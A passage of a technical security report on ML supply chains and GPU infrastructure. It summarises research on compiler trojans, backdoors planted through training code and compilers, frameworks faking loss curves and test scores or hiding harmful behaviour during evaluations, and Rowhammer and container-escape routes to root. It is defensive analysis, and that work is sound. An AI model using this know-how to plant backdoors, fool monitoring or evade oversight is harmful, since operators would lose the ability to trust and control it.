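From then on, nobody can find the flaw by reading the source of either program. Reproducible builds don't expose it either if every builder uses a descendant of the infected compiler. Thompson added that an attacker could do the same in an assembler, a loader or a processor's microcode, and that the lower the level, the harder the flaw would be to detect.

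The attack is fragile over long periods because its rules must keep recognising programs as their source code changes. But simpler versions have spread. In 2009, antivirus companies found Induc, a virus that altered a library in the Delphi programming tools. Programs compiled with an infected copy of the tools then carried the virus to other developers.

### Diverse double-compiling

David A. Wheeler, a software security researcher, developed a test for Thompson's attack in a 2005 paper and a 2009 doctoral dissertation. It uses a second compiler to check the first. Let A be the suspect compiler, s its published source, and T a different compiler that can also compile s. Write A(s) for the program that A produces from s. In the simplest case, where A compiled itself, the test runs as follows:

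1. Compile s with A and confirm that A(s) = A. An infected compiler also passes this step, which mainly confirms that the tester has the right source and settings.
2. Compile s with T to produce a new compiler, B = T(s). Its bytes will normally differ from A's, because T generates different machine code. Its behaviour should be the same as an honest A's, because both come from s.
3. Compile s again, this time with B, and compare the result, B(s), with A.

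If A is clean, A and B follow the same procedure on the same input, so B(s) and A are bit-for-bit identical. If A contains Thompson's hidden rules, B still lacks them because T had no rule for inserting them, so B(s) is clean and differs from A.

The result holds only if the tester has the complete source and build instructions, and T supports every language feature that s uses. The compiler must also be deterministic, always giving the same output for the same input. The operating system, hardware and comparison program must not tamper with the test, so the test is of little use on a server where the attacker has root.

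The compiler T only has to be free of hidden rules that affect this particular test, so an old or obscure compiler may be a good choice. The tester can repeat the procedure with other compilers, and an attacker would then need to have subverted each of them in a compatible way to avoid detection.

Wheeler gave a formal proof and tried the method on four compilers. One was GCC, a large and widely used compiler, and another was a small Lisp compiler containing a deliberate Thompson-style attack, which the test exposed. A match proves that the compiler corresponds to its source, but someone still has to read the source to check that it isn't malicious.

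### GPU code that the framework generates while running

Both ideas apply only partly to modern ML frameworks, because some of the code that runs on the GPU does not yet exist when someone checks the package. PyTorch's `torch.compile` examines a model as it runs and generates GPU kernels for it. On Nvidia hardware, it usually writes these kernels in the Triton language. The Triton compiler translates them into PTX, an intermediate language, and Nvidia's assembler turns the PTX into instructions for the particular GPU.

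A signature on PyTorch or Triton covers the program that generates the kernels but not the kernels themselves. Their content depends on the model, the size of its inputs and the type of GPU. The framework may also time several versions and keep the fastest, so two uncompromised servers can have different code, and a simple comparison of hashes would produce false alarms. Frameworks save finished kernels on disk for reuse, which gives an attacker who can write to that folder another place to insert code after all the package checks have passed.

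Thompson's warning still applies, since a malicious assembler could alter every kernel it processed. The self-perpetuating part of his attack would have to be elsewhere, because Nvidia's assembler runs on the server's main processor but produces GPU code, so it does not compile itself. Testers could use diverse double-compiling on the ordinary compilers that build PyTorch and Triton, both of which have public source, but they can't use it on Nvidia's assembler without the source. AMD publishes the source of its GPU compiler, which gives outsiders more to examine.

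An operator could avoid much of the problem by generating kernels in advance on a separate machine, signing them, and switching off generation on the servers that run the model. This suits a finished model better than research, where engineers change the model constantly. A compromised framework could still generate and run unsigned kernels unless something beneath it, such as the GPU, blocked them.

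### What AI publishers sign

Nvidia signs the Linux package repositories from which administrators install CUDA and Nvidia drivers. Since March 2025 it has also signed the models it publishes in NGC, its software catalogue. The checks available for PyTorch depend on where a user downloads it. PyPI lists a SHA-256 hash for every PyTorch file it hosts and displays any attestation that comes with the file. Many users instead install GPU versions from PyTorch's own index, which PyPI's attestations do not cover.

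Nvidia signs models using a format from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group that released version 1.0 of its model-signing tool in April 2025. The tool hashes every file in a model, including the weights and settings, and signs the list of hashes, so nobody can swap a file unnoticed. Hugging Face lets publishers sign their changes but doesn't require it. Its users can also pin a model to an exact revision, which works much like a pinned hash.

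A signed model can still be unsafe. A signed pickle file can run code when a program loads it, and the signature does not show what the publisher trained the model to do. Rebuilding the model to check it is rarely practical, because that would mean repeating the training at full cost. Even a faithful repeat would usually give slightly different weights, because GPUs may add numbers in a different order each time.

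The table below assumes that the user carries out each check before running the software, on a machine the attacker does not control.

| Measure | Malicious package | Hijacked build system | Model file that runs code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinned hash | Blocks a substitute for an approved file, but accepts malware that the user pinned | Keeps users on the earlier release until they update | Blocks a later swap, but not a file that was malicious from the start |
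| Signature | Blocks impostors who lack the publisher's key | Fails, because the build system signs the malware | Identifies the key holder, but a signed file can still run code |
| Build provenance | Exposes uploads that bypassed the expected workflow | Helps only if the record names the true source and the user checks it | Helps little, because it shows where a file came from and not what it does |
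| Reproducible build | Exposes contents that do not come from the public source | Exposes code added during the build, unless every builder has the same compromised tools | Rarely practical for weights |
| Diverse double-compiling | Exposes a compiler that does not match its source | Exposes an infected compiler in the build system, but not other tampering | Does not apply |

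## What a compromised framework can read, change and falsify

If malicious code in the ML framework has passed every check, it runs inside a job with the permissions of the user account that started the job, but without root access. It can read or change whatever the job handles and write false records of what happened.

### Reading weights, data and credentials

A developer can encrypt weights on disk and on the network, but the job normally has to decrypt them before the GPU can use them, and a compromised framework can then copy them. Developers usually split a large model across many servers, so each process holds only part of it. This offers little protection, because every server in the job normally runs the same framework, and the malicious code on each server can copy its part.

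During training, a compromised framework can read every batch of data, including private or licensed material. During inference, it can read customers' prompts and the model's answers. Encrypting the customer's connection doesn't prevent this, because the text has to reach the model in readable form. The framework can also take the credentials the job uses to open storage or report results, which may give access to models the job never loaded.

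An attacker still has to get the stolen material out. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up two terabytes, which is a lot to send unnoticed over the connections an ordinary job needs.

### Stealing a model and sabotaging it

A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original working as before. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) distinguish this kind of attack from attacks on a model's integrity. They divide integrity attacks into model sabotage, which makes a model less capable, and model subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. One means of subversion is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger such as a particular phrase.

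Theft and sabotage need different defences. Limits on outgoing data can stop a thief, but a saboteur can put all the instructions in the malicious package and send nothing out. They also harm different people, since a backdoor affects everyone who relies on the model, including customers who never had access to the weights.

States have sabotaged calculations before. SentinelLABS's *fast16* (2026) describes malware, with core components from 2005, that altered high-precision calculation software in memory to give wrong results. The malware also spread between machines, apparently so that every computer in a facility would give the same wrong answer and repeating a calculation on another one would not expose the error. It used a kernel driver, which gave it more power than malicious code in a framework has. But a framework already performs the job's calculations, so an attacker who controls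 it can alter them without a driver.

Dave Banerjee considers poisoned training data the main threat to integrity and direct tampering with weights a lower priority. He argues that developers can spot crude tampering, such as adding random noise to the weights, by comparing a model with its saved checkpoints (copies of the weights made during training) and the error recorded for each one. This works against an intruder who alters a stored file, but much less well against a compromised framework, because the framework writes both the checkpoints and the error record. The framework can also poison the training data in memory, after anyone has inspected the stored copy.

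### Backdoors inserted by training code

Training repeatedly calculates the loss, a number that measures how wrong a model's answers are. The framework uses the loss to calculate gradients, which indicate how to adjust each weight to reduce it. Code that controls the loss therefore controls what the model learns.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, tested an attack in which the attacker could change only the code that computes the loss. They called the attack blind because the attacker never saw the training data, the running code or the finished model. During training, the malicious code made altered copies of some examples with labels the attacker chose, and included the model's errors on them in the loss. The rest of the training program was unmodified, and it trained the model on both the intended task and the attacker's task.

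| Model's ordinary task | Trigger | Effect of the trigger | Ordinary accuracy without and with the backdoor | Accuracy on the attacker's task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise objects, trained from scratch | A nine-pixel pattern | The model answers "hen" | 65.3% and 65.3% | 99% |
| Recognise objects, adapted from an existing model | One pixel | The model answers "hen" | 69.1% and 68.9% | 99% |
| Count the faces in a photograph | One pixel | The model identifies four particular people | 87.3% and 86.9% | 62% |
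| Judge whether film reviews are positive | The name "Ed Wood" | The model calls the review positive | 91.4% and 91.3% | 98% |

Anyone who tested these models on ordinary inputs would have seen almost no difference from untampered ones. The film-review backdoor didn't require the attacker to alter an input, because any review that mentioned the director's name would trigger it. Tampering can also breach privacy. A building's owner could install the face-counting model to count visitors, and it could secretly identify some of them.

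The attack left traces because it slowed training and used more memory. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov reduced this overhead by altering only a tenth of the batches, late in training. To notice the remaining slowdown, a developer would need to know how long the job should take. Reviewers could also have found the malicious code by reading it. The automated tests in three popular PyTorch code collections offered much weaker protection because they checked only the shape of the loss (how many numbers it contained and in what arrangement), not its value.

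These models were small by current standards, but size may not be much of an obstacle. Banerjee and Aarne cite research by Anthropic in which 250 malicious documents were enough to put a backdoor in language models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. A compromised framework could add that many documents in memory without changing the stored dataset.

Banerjee proposes a check for developers who can guarantee that nobody has altered their training data. They could run the whole dataset through the finished model and watch for bad behaviour, which should expose both the backdoor and its trigger. A compromised framework could defeat this check by creating the trigger during training, because the stored data may then not contain it.

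### Backdoors inserted by compilers

An attacker can also add the backdoor after training, when a compiler turns the finished model into code for a particular chip. *ImpNet* (Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this by modifying TVM, a widely used compiler for AI models, so that it added a test for a trigger to every model it compiled. If the trigger was present, the compiled model gave the attacker's answer. The backdoor worked every time in the paper's tests and did not reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs.

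The model's training data, weights and design stayed clean, so any check on those would have passed. Testing the compiled model with many inputs wouldn't have helped either. The image trigger was a pattern with 300 bits of entropy, so someone who knew its general form would still have to search 2<sup>300</sup> possibilities. The text trigger had only 22 bits, but it did not occur anywhere in Wikipedia.

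An expert who already knew about the attack could find it in the compiled code, where it added about 600 lines to a function of 12,000. Clifford and colleagues thought this impractical as a general defence. They also considered running each input twice, once with a little random noise to disrupt the trigger, but this doubles the computation, and an attacker could design a trigger that still works with the noise. They concluded that users need reliable provenance for the whole process, including the compiler.

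More recent attacks work with a compiler that nobody has tampered with. They exploit the way computers round numbers, which means that the order of an addition can change its result. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (Möller, Imgrund and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. Squaring 10,000 numbers, each equal to 0.01, and adding up the results should give exactly 1, but an Nvidia A100 GPU gave about 0.99999994 and the newer H100 gave about 0.99999905. Compilers cause similar differences when they rearrange a calculation to make it faster.

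Write M(x) for the original model's scores on an input x, and C(x) for those of the compiled version. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, distinguish three meanings of the claim that the two models are equivalent:

1. M(x) = C(x) for every possible input, so all the scores match exactly.
2. M(x) and C(x) have the same highest-scoring answer for every possible input, though the scores may differ.
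3. M(x) and C(x) have the same highest-scoring answer for every input that someone has tested.

Chen and colleagues tested three compilers, including PyTorch's own, with 100 inputs for each model. All three compilers met the third standard but none met the first, although the scores differed by less than a millionth. Checking the second would require testing every possible input, which no one can do, so an attacker can hide a backdoor that is triggered by an untested input.

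To show this, the researchers prepared six image-recognition models in which a trigger did nothing before compilation. Four backdoor detectors found nothing unusual. After compilation, the trigger produced the attacker's answer 96.6% to 100% of the time, while the models' answers to ordinary inputs hardly changed. The researchers also searched 100 popular public models and found that compilation could change the answers of 31 of them on some inputs. Those models were already almost evenly divided between two answers on these inputs, so the changes are evidence of fragility, not of existing backdoors.

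Möller and colleagues used the type of GPU as the trigger. They altered image-recognition models so that a chosen picture got one answer on one type of GPU and a different answer on another. This worked more than 94% of the time for every combination of model and device pair they tried except one, in which the two devices' calculations were identical. The method only affected pictures chosen in advance, and it became unreliable beyond about four per model.

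*Trusted Weights, Treacherous Optimizations?* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to seven open language models with about 1 to 8 billion weights. The backdoor worked only when the prompt contained a trigger and the model had been sped up with one of the standard methods. The average success rate was 85.1% with PyTorch's compiler and 95.4% when the model used less precise numbers. It fell to 55.3% when models prepared for PyTorch's compiler ran on vLLM instead. The tasks had only two possible answers, so 55.3% is weaker evidence than it sounds.

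In all three studies, the attacker supplied the weights and the victim's software was uncompromised. Malicious code in a training job has at least as much control over the weights, so it could presumably plant the same kind of backdoor. A developer who tested the model on a clean machine could still miss the backdoor if that machine had a different GPU or ran the model without the compiler. Tests on clean machines therefore need to use the same settings and hardware as the finished service.

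Wang and colleagues found that a little further training on trusted data reduced the backdoor's success rate to 2% or less. But the further training would have to run on an uncompromised framework, and the researchers did not test a backdoor designed to survive it.

### Errors that look like ordinary bugs

A framework can produce wrong results for a long time without crashing. *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines 116 confirmed bugs in which `torch.compile` gave wrong answers with no error message. Bugs of this type made up 19.2% of the high-priority problems reported to PyTorch over a year. One of them stopped a training run of OLMo, an openly published language model, from converging on a good solution. Five leading testing tools together found only 33.8% of the bugs in the paper's test set.

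Commercial services have had the same problem. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a change in August 2025 that triggered a hidden bug in the compiler for Google's TPU chips and altered how Claude selected words. InfoQ (2025) reports that the bug affected requests to Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. Two other faults overlapped with it, and the mixed symptoms made the causes hard to separate.

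All of these errors were accidents. A saboteur could make an error rarer or limit it to certain inputs, and anyone who found it might reasonably take it for another bug. Better tools for comparing models would help with both accidental bugs and sabotage. *ProCerDCL* (2026) presents a method that gives a probabilistic guarantee that a compiled model agrees with the original near a given input. Its test cases include a real bug in which a compiler replaced one way of resampling an image with a cruder one. The comparison is only useful against an attacker if the original model's outputs come from software the attacker doesn't control.

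### False logs and test scores

Engineers usually judge a training run by numbers the framework supplies, such as the loss at each step. Malicious code there can alter the gradients and still report a smooth, plausible loss curve.

Test scores have the same weakness. An evaluation script sends questions to the model through the framework and counts the correct answers. A compromised framework could change the count. It could also detect the test from the name of the script or the dataset, and switch off the harmful behaviour while the test runs. Even a correctly counted score would then be misleading about how the model behaves for customers.

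Banerjee and Aarne consider sabotage relatively easy to detect, because a less capable model scores worse on benchmarks. That holds only if the benchmark runs on separate software. Repeating the benchmark on another server with the same compromised package may give the same false result. The creators of fast16 seem to have intended a similar effect on their victims' calculations.

### A worked example: the hash of a checkpoint

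Suppose a training job reaches step 50,000, saves a checkpoint to shared storage and writes the file's SHA-256 hash to its log. An auditor wants to use the hash to confirm that the company later deploys the model it trained.

If the framework computed a checkpoint's hash, the log entry doesn't prove which checkpoint was saved. The framework could have saved one file and reported the hash of another, or made up a hash. It could also have saved two checkpoints, a clean one for the auditor and an altered one for customers. Calling a separate hashing program doesn't solve this, because the result still comes back through the compromised process, which can replace it before writing the log. A signature from the job would show only that the job had reported that hash.

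A second machine, with its own software and credentials, can read the file directly from storage and compute its hash. If the logged hash was false, the two will differ, so a careful attacker will log the true hash of whatever file the framework saved. The second hash is still useful as a reliable reference for that file. The company can check the file against this reference each time it loads the model, and so detect what Banerjee calls a model swap, in which an intruder replaces the approved weights with a poisoned version. This check works only if the job can't alter the reference and the machine that loads the file does the comparison with software the attacker doesn't control.

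The second machine cannot detect tampering that happened before the framework saved the file. If malicious code altered the gradients at step 30,000, the checkpoint at step 50,000 already contains the effects. The second machine hashes the altered weights correctly, and every later comparison succeeds. No hash of the clean weights exists for comparison, because the clean training run never took place. Detecting this tampering requires checking the calculation itself, for instance by repeating part of it on separate machines.

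The hash also cannot detect tampering after the file is loaded. A compromised framework on the company's inference servers could load the correct file and then change the weights in memory, alter the answers, or compile the model with a backdoor like ImpNet's.

### Why protection from the host does not help

A company that rents servers may use a confidential virtual machine to protect its job from the host's owner. The host's operating system and hypervisor cannot read the virtual machine's memory. But the framework is part of the job, so it has to run inside the virtual machine too. The hardware decrypts memory for every program inside that has permission to use it, so malicious code in the framework can still read the unencrypted weights and prompts.

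Attestation can help if it covers the framework's files, but not if the company has approved the malicious version by mistake. It also misses any package the job downloads after the hardware has recorded the hashes. Shielding the job's memory from the host can make an attack harder to notice, because the host's security software can no longer inspect that memory.

### What this attacker still lacks

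Without root, the malicious code can't normally read other users' files or the memory of their programs. It also can't alter records that the operating-system kernel keeps, or replace the GPU driver. An operator can use these limits by running evaluations under a different account with separately installed software, and by giving each job credentials that expire quickly and open only the files it needs.

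The code also has no direct access to the memory of other hosts. This limit mainly protects machines outside the job, such as the one that hashes checkpoints, provided that they don't install the same package or accept commands from the job. It protects the servers within a job less, because they run the same framework and accept work from one another.

A compromised framework cannot read keys held in separate hardware, such as a security module that signs data but never reveals its key. But if the job has permission to request signatures, malicious code can use the module to sign a false report, and the signature will be valid. The module therefore needs its own rules about what it will sign. After discovering the attack, the operator can withdraw the job's permission without replacing the key.

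A firewall on a separate device is outside the attacker's control, so it can block connections to unknown addresses and limit how much data the job sends, whatever the framework reports. The compromised framework can still misuse permitted connections, for example by hiding pieces of the weights in the model's answers.

All these limits depend on the code staying confined to the job's user account, but flaws in GPU drivers and container software have allowed ordinary jobs to gain root on the host.

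## How an ordinary GPU job can become root on the host

User permissions and the GPU driver's page tables usually keep a job out of other users' files and memory, and a container adds another barrier. But a GPU can bypass these barriers because it can read and write the server's main memory directly, without going through the processor. Separate hardware called the IOMMU (input-output memory management unit) can confine each device to the parts of main memory that the operating system has opened to it, such as the buffers a GPU uses to exchange messages with its driver. If the IOMMU is off, the GPU can reach all of main memory, including the kernel's own data. Many machines run this way because "off" is the default BIOS setting, according to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026).

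### The container toolkit flaw

A container normally has no access to the host's GPUs, so software on the host has to provide it. For Nvidia GPUs, this is usually the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which many managed AI services in the large clouds rely on. Just before a container starts, the toolkit runs a helper program as root on the host.

Wiz's *NVIDIAScape*, published in July 2025, describes a flaw in this helper, publicly catalogued as CVE-2025-23266 and rated 9.0 out of 10 for severity. The helper inherited environment variables from the container image, so whoever wrote the image could set them to make the helper run the image's own code as root on the host.

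The container's isolation stayed intact, but it restricts only programs inside the container. The helper ran outside and acted on instructions from inside. Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy, because an outsider has tricked it into using its authority for them.

An attacker only had to get a malicious image started on a host with version 1.17.7 or earlier of the toolkit. The host did not need to be reachable from the internet. Any customer of a service that let customers run their own containers could do this. Elsewhere, an attacker could tamper with a stored image or persuade a developer to run a malicious one. On a shared server, root access would expose every other customer's models and data.

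Wiz's researchers reported the flaw in May 2025 at Pwn2Own Berlin, a hacking contest. Nvidia's fix, version 1.17.8, stops such variables from reaching the helper. Wiz had already disclosed another flaw in the same toolkit, CVE-2024-0132, that also gave control of the host. Wiz advises against relying on containers alone to separate customers and recommends at least one stronger barrier, such as a virtual machine.

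A year after the fix, some providers had still not installed it. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) describes how the research company SemiAnalysis tested 32 clusters from 25 GPU cloud providers between April and July 2026. At several providers, the testers could still use the old flaw to escape a container and gain root. But the containers ran inside virtual machines, so the testers gained root only on the virtual machine, which supports Wiz's advice. They did not try to break out of the virtual machines, so the results don't show how well those would have withstood an attack.

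### Rowhammer, page tables and error correction

An update can repair the toolkit but not a weakness in the memory chips. These chips store each bit as a small electrical charge and arrange the bits in rows. Reading one row many times in quick succession makes charge leak from the rows beside it, and a bit there may eventually flip. This effect, called Rowhammer, lets a program change memory it has no permission to write by reading memory it is allowed to read.

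The chips restore every row's charge at regular intervals, every 32 milliseconds in the GDDR6 memory of many graphics cards, so the attacker has to flip a bit within that time. Modern chips also detect unusually heavy use of a row and refresh its neighbours early. Attackers get around this by reading many decoy rows, so that the chip fails to detect the rows they are using to cause the flip.

The GPU's page tables are an attractive target because the driver keeps them in the GPU's own memory. Each entry contains a physical address, and flipping one bit of it makes the entry point somewhere else. If the entry then points to another of the attacker's page tables, the attacker's program can edit its own address mappings and so reach all of the GPU's memory. Each entry also records whether its address is on the GPU or in the server's main memory, so an attacker who can edit entries may be able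 to reach the host too.

Error-correcting memory (ECC) adds check bits to each small block of data. The type on Nvidia's workstation cards corrects one wrong bit per block and detects two. Codes of this type use only bit patterns that differ from one another in at least four places:

- After one flip, the original is still the nearest valid pattern, so the hardware can restore it.
- After two flips, another valid pattern may be just as near, so the hardware can only report an error.
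- After three flips, the data may be a single bit away from the wrong pattern. The hardware then flips a fourth bit and counts the error as corrected.

On the RTX A6000, a popular workstation card, ECC takes up 6.25% of the memory and can slow AI work by as much as 10%. Hu, Brown and colleagues report in *GDDRHammer* that ECC is off by default on GPUs with GDDR6 memory.

### From ruined models to root

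*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) demonstrated the first Rowhammer attack on a separate graphics card, an RTX A6000. The researchers found eight bit flips across four banks, which are sections of a memory chip, and needed at least about 12,000 activations of a row to cause one. They attacked a model belonging to another user who took turns on the same card. A single flip cut the accuracy of each of five image-recognition models from as much as 80% to below 1%.

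One bit can do this much damage because of how computers store fractions. In the 16-bit format that the researchers attacked, each number includes an exponent that sets its scale. Flipping the exponent's highest bit from 0 to 1 multiplies the number by 65,536, so a weight of 0.01 becomes about 655. A developer would soon notice a model this badly broken, so the attack is a crude form of sabotage.

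Nvidia confirmed the problem and in July 2025 recommended turning on ECC. This was good advice against GPUHammer, because all eight bit flips were single-bit errors, which ECC could correct.

In spring 2026, two other teams used bit flips in page tables to reach the host's memory. Hu and colleagues, who developed GDDRHammer, tested 25 cards and found that nearly all the RTX A6000s were vulnerable, so the card in the first study was not a rare defective one. GDDRHammer let an ordinary user's program read and write all of the host's memory. The other team's attack, GeForge, also worked on a consumer card. Tom's Hardware's *New GeForge and GDDRHammer attacks can fully infiltrate your system* reports 1,171 bit flips on an RTX 3060 and 202 on an RTX A6000. Both attacks needed the IOMMU to be off, so turning it on was an obvious response.

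GPUBreach, published the same spring, showed that this was not enough. Lin and colleagues attacked an RTX A6000 with ECC off and the IOMMU on. They found 34 bit flips in six banks, nine of them in useful positions. Each useful flip took about three hours of preparation. They then managed to redirect a page-table entry to a location they controlled in 22 of 50 attempts. Including retries, taking over the GPU's memory took 17 seconds on average.

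The IOMMU still blocked the GPU from accessing memory outside the permitted buffers. But the driver treated messages in those buffers as coming from the GPU's trusted firmware and did not check their stated lengths. A false length made the driver write past the buffer into kernel memory. The IOMMU could not prevent this because the driver runs on the main processor. The driver acted as a confused deputy, like the container helper, and the attacker's program gained root. The attack also assumed that the attacker could find certain kernel addresses by other means.

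Lin and colleagues found dozens of places where the driver used data from the GPU without checking it. They proposed treating all such data as untrusted and keeping page tables well away from users' data. When they disclosed the attack in November 2025, Nvidia replied that it might update its Rowhammer notice. Google paid them a $600 reward.

Control of the GPU's memory was dangerous even without root. The researchers copied a language model's weights from a running inference server and recovered another program's secret key in 44 of 1,000 attempts. They also changed a single instruction in cuBLAS, a mathematics library that PyTorch uses, while it was in GPU memory. This reduced the accuracy of five image-recognition models from between 57% and 80% to about 0.1% and changed their running time by less than 7%. Checking the hashes of the weights and the installed software would not have detected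 the change, because it altered neither.

### Root with error correction on

*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that, unlike GPUBreach, works with ECC on. Earlier attacks spent much of their effort on decoys, but this one concentrates on the rows next to the target, activating them 6.6 times as often as GPUHammer did. With ECC off, it produced between about 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte on four workstation cards. Gaining root on the RTX A6000 took 1.1 minutes, including preparation, compared with 21.9 hours using GPUHammer's method. It took between 0.6 and 1.2 minutes on the other three cards.

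With so many flips, two or three are more likely to land in the same block and defeat ECC. The researchers could test this only on the A6000, because they rented the other cards from a cloud company that did not let them turn ECC on. In four banks, they found 94 errors that ECC detected but could not correct, and one silent error that it "corrected" to the wrong value. The silent error and 26 of the 94 others were in positions useful for an attack.

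The GPU stops every program after detecting an error it can't correct, but this takes up to 10 milliseconds, during which the attacker's program can still use the corrupted page table. This was long enough to gain root with the IOMMU off, but too short to apply GPUBreach's method of getting past the IOMMU directly. With the IOMMU on as well, only the silent error gave root. Finding the vulnerable positions took about four days, and the attack took less than two minutes.

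Gaining root with both protections on therefore depended on one error position in one card. This proves that the attack is possible, but it is little evidence of how many other cards have such a position. The A5000 may be at greater risk, since it produced two triple flips with ECC off, but nobody has reported testing it with ECC on. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* said that the attack gained root on all four cards with ECC on, which is a broader claim than the paper makes.

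An attacker who only wants to disrupt work needs less luck. On the A6000 with ECC enabled, the attack caused about one uncorrectable error an hour, and each one killed every job on the card. The researchers estimated that a cloud server could lose about five and a half hours of operation a day this way. Within 18 hours, the card had used up the spare rows in one memory bank and marked itself as eligible for replacement.

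| Attack | Flips per gigabyte on an RTX A6000 | Protections on when it worked | Most serious result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer, 2025 | 16 | None needed to be off except ECC | Ruined accuracy of another user's model |
| GeForge, 2026 | 18 | Neither | Control of the host |
| GDDRHammer, 2026 | 758 | Neither | Access to all of the host's memory |
| GPUBreach, 2026 | 45 | IOMMU | Root on the host |
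| GPUThor, 2026 | 114,488 | ECC and IOMMU | Root on the host |

Lin and colleagues compiled these rates in the GPUThor paper. The teams hammered different banks for different lengths of time, so small differences between the rates mean little.

Nvidia learned of GPUThor in April 2026 and issued a new security notice in August, which OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing power among research institutions, summarised for its members. Nvidia now recommends using ECC and the IOMMU together, monitoring memory errors and unexpected resets, and reviewing who shares each GPU. It recommends its data-centre products for greater assurance. It also says a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the route to root. The test results mostly support this, since the IOMMU stopped 26 of the 27 useful errors from giving root on the host.

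Monitoring can also miss an attack. The counter of corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand, and a silent error does not cause a memory row to be replaced. Lin and colleagues suggest stronger error correction or memory that counts how often each row is activated, but both would require new hardware. They planned to release their attack code on 15 November, according to The Next Web, which would let people who could not have developed the attack use it.

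### What researchers have tested on data-centre GPUs

All successful demonstrations have been on workstation or consumer cards with GDDR6 memory. The largest AI data centres mostly use GPUs with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which stacks memory chips beside the processor. No one has publicly demonstrated a Rowhammer bit flip on a data-centre GPU with HBM.

There is little evidence that these GPUs are safe. Lin and colleagues found no flips on an A100, an HBM card, but they used GPUHammer's much weaker method. GPUThor found none on an A30, which has an older type of HBM, after trying its stronger patterns on one gigabyte of memory. It also found none on the A10, L4 and L40, which are data-centre cards without HBM. The A10 has the same basic chip design as the A5000 and A6000, so the difference may come from the memory chips and their built-in defences. A pattern designed to get around those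 defences might still cause flips.

The papers rely on inference for newer cards. The GPUHammer researchers expected the H100 to be unaffected because its memory chips have built-in error correction, which probably hides single flips. According to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*, Hopper and Blackwell cards with this feature use it automatically. Lin and colleagues point out that similar protection in ordinary server memory has failed against multiple flips. They also argue that a triple flip on an A100 would still let an attacker gain root, because its error correction has the same limits. They may be right, but nobody has produced a triple flip on an A100.

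The driver weakness depends less on the type of card. GPUBreach confirmed the route from the GPU to root on an L4 and a laptop RTX 3080, using simulated bit flips. If an attacker found another way to control an HBM card's memory, the same route might work there. GPUBreach lists two settings as unknown: GPUs divided by Nvidia's Multi-Instance GPU feature, which gives each user a separate part of the hardware, and GPUs in confidential-computing mode.

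### How GPU clouds separate their customers

SemiAnalysis found many of the failures in its 2026 tests using only public descriptions of known flaws, some more than three years old, and ordinary network tools. At one provider, several customers shared a container control system whose software was more than two years out of date, and a management service on each server was reachable from the public internet. Using two of their own accounts, the testers showed that one customer could run code in another's environment. One real customer there sold access to AI models, so an attacker could have read prompts from that company's users and perhaps changed the answers.

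Networks were another weak point. GPU servers often exchange data over InfiniBand, a fast network that uses keys to separate customers. One provider had left a default key active, and Nanos and colleagues could see 532 machine names and connection points, some belonging to other customers. They stopped there, so we don't know whether they could have entered those machines. The exposure is still worrying for AI jobs because PyTorch's distributed features rely on the network to block unauthorised access.

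At another provider, a monitoring dashboard showed customers only their own data, but the access key behind it could read every customer's records, including those of banks, AI research institutions and a national intelligence agency.

Some providers separate customers with a data processing unit (DPU), a network card that contains a small computer. It can enforce firewall rules even if an attacker has root on the host, but only if the host can't administer it. Nvidia's default setting lets the host's administrator manage the DPU, and in a cloud that rents out whole servers, the customer is that administrator. The testers found at least one host with the link to its DPU still open. Nvidia offers a stricter setting that closes this link.

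The providers fixed or confirmed fixes for the reported problems within 90 days. Nanos and colleagues don't say how many providers failed each test, so their results can't show how common each fault is. SemiAnalysis also publishes ratings of these companies, which gives it an interest in showing that security differs between them. But the faults were basic, and the testers demonstrated several of them directly.

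Leading AI laboratories usually rent whole servers and limit what the provider's staff can do on them. Renting the whole server removes the risk from other customers on the same machine, but not the risk from the laboratory's own software. A malicious package in a training job can already run code on the GPU, which is the main requirement for the Rowhammer attacks.

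## What root on the host and control of the firmware put out of trust

Suppose an attacker gains root on an ordinary GPU server, one that lacks the hardware to shield jobs from the host's administrator. The attacker then controls the operating-system kernel, which enforces most of the server's rules and supplies most of the information that its other programs report. The protections that still work are mainly those the operator had placed on another machine before the break-in.

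### Files and disks

The kernel uses file permissions to control which accounts can open which files. Root can bypass these permissions, change them, or act as any other user, so an attacker with root access can read and alter everything on the server's own drives.

Files on a separate storage server are safer if that server controls which files each host can open. Many network file systems instead rely on the host to identify the user making each request. Storage servers often refuse requests from root, but the attacker can send requests as the user who owns the weights. If each job has its own short-lived storage key, the attacker gets only the files that jobs on this host could open.

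Disk encryption protects the data on a drive that someone steals or throws away. On a running server, the kernel keeps the key in memory and decrypts the disk for any program with permission to read it, so an attacker with root can read the files. An attacker who copies a separately encrypted file, such as an archived checkpoint, still can't read it if the key is kept only on another machine.

### Monitoring, logs and GPU counters

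A monitoring agent is a program that watches a host and reports suspicious activity to a central service. An attacker with root can switch it off, but the service may detect that the reports have stopped. A more careful attacker leaves the agent running and alters the kernel to give it a false list of programs and connections. Root on the host doesn't let the attacker tamper with sensors on network switches, though most of the traffic they monitor is encrypted. If the attacker has root only inside a virtual machine, they can't tamper with monitoring in the hypervisor either.

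Local logs can't be trusted either, apart from entries already copied to a machine where the host can't delete them. The most useful entries are often those from the break-in itself, and if a host sends its logs once a minute, the attacker has up to a minute to remove them.

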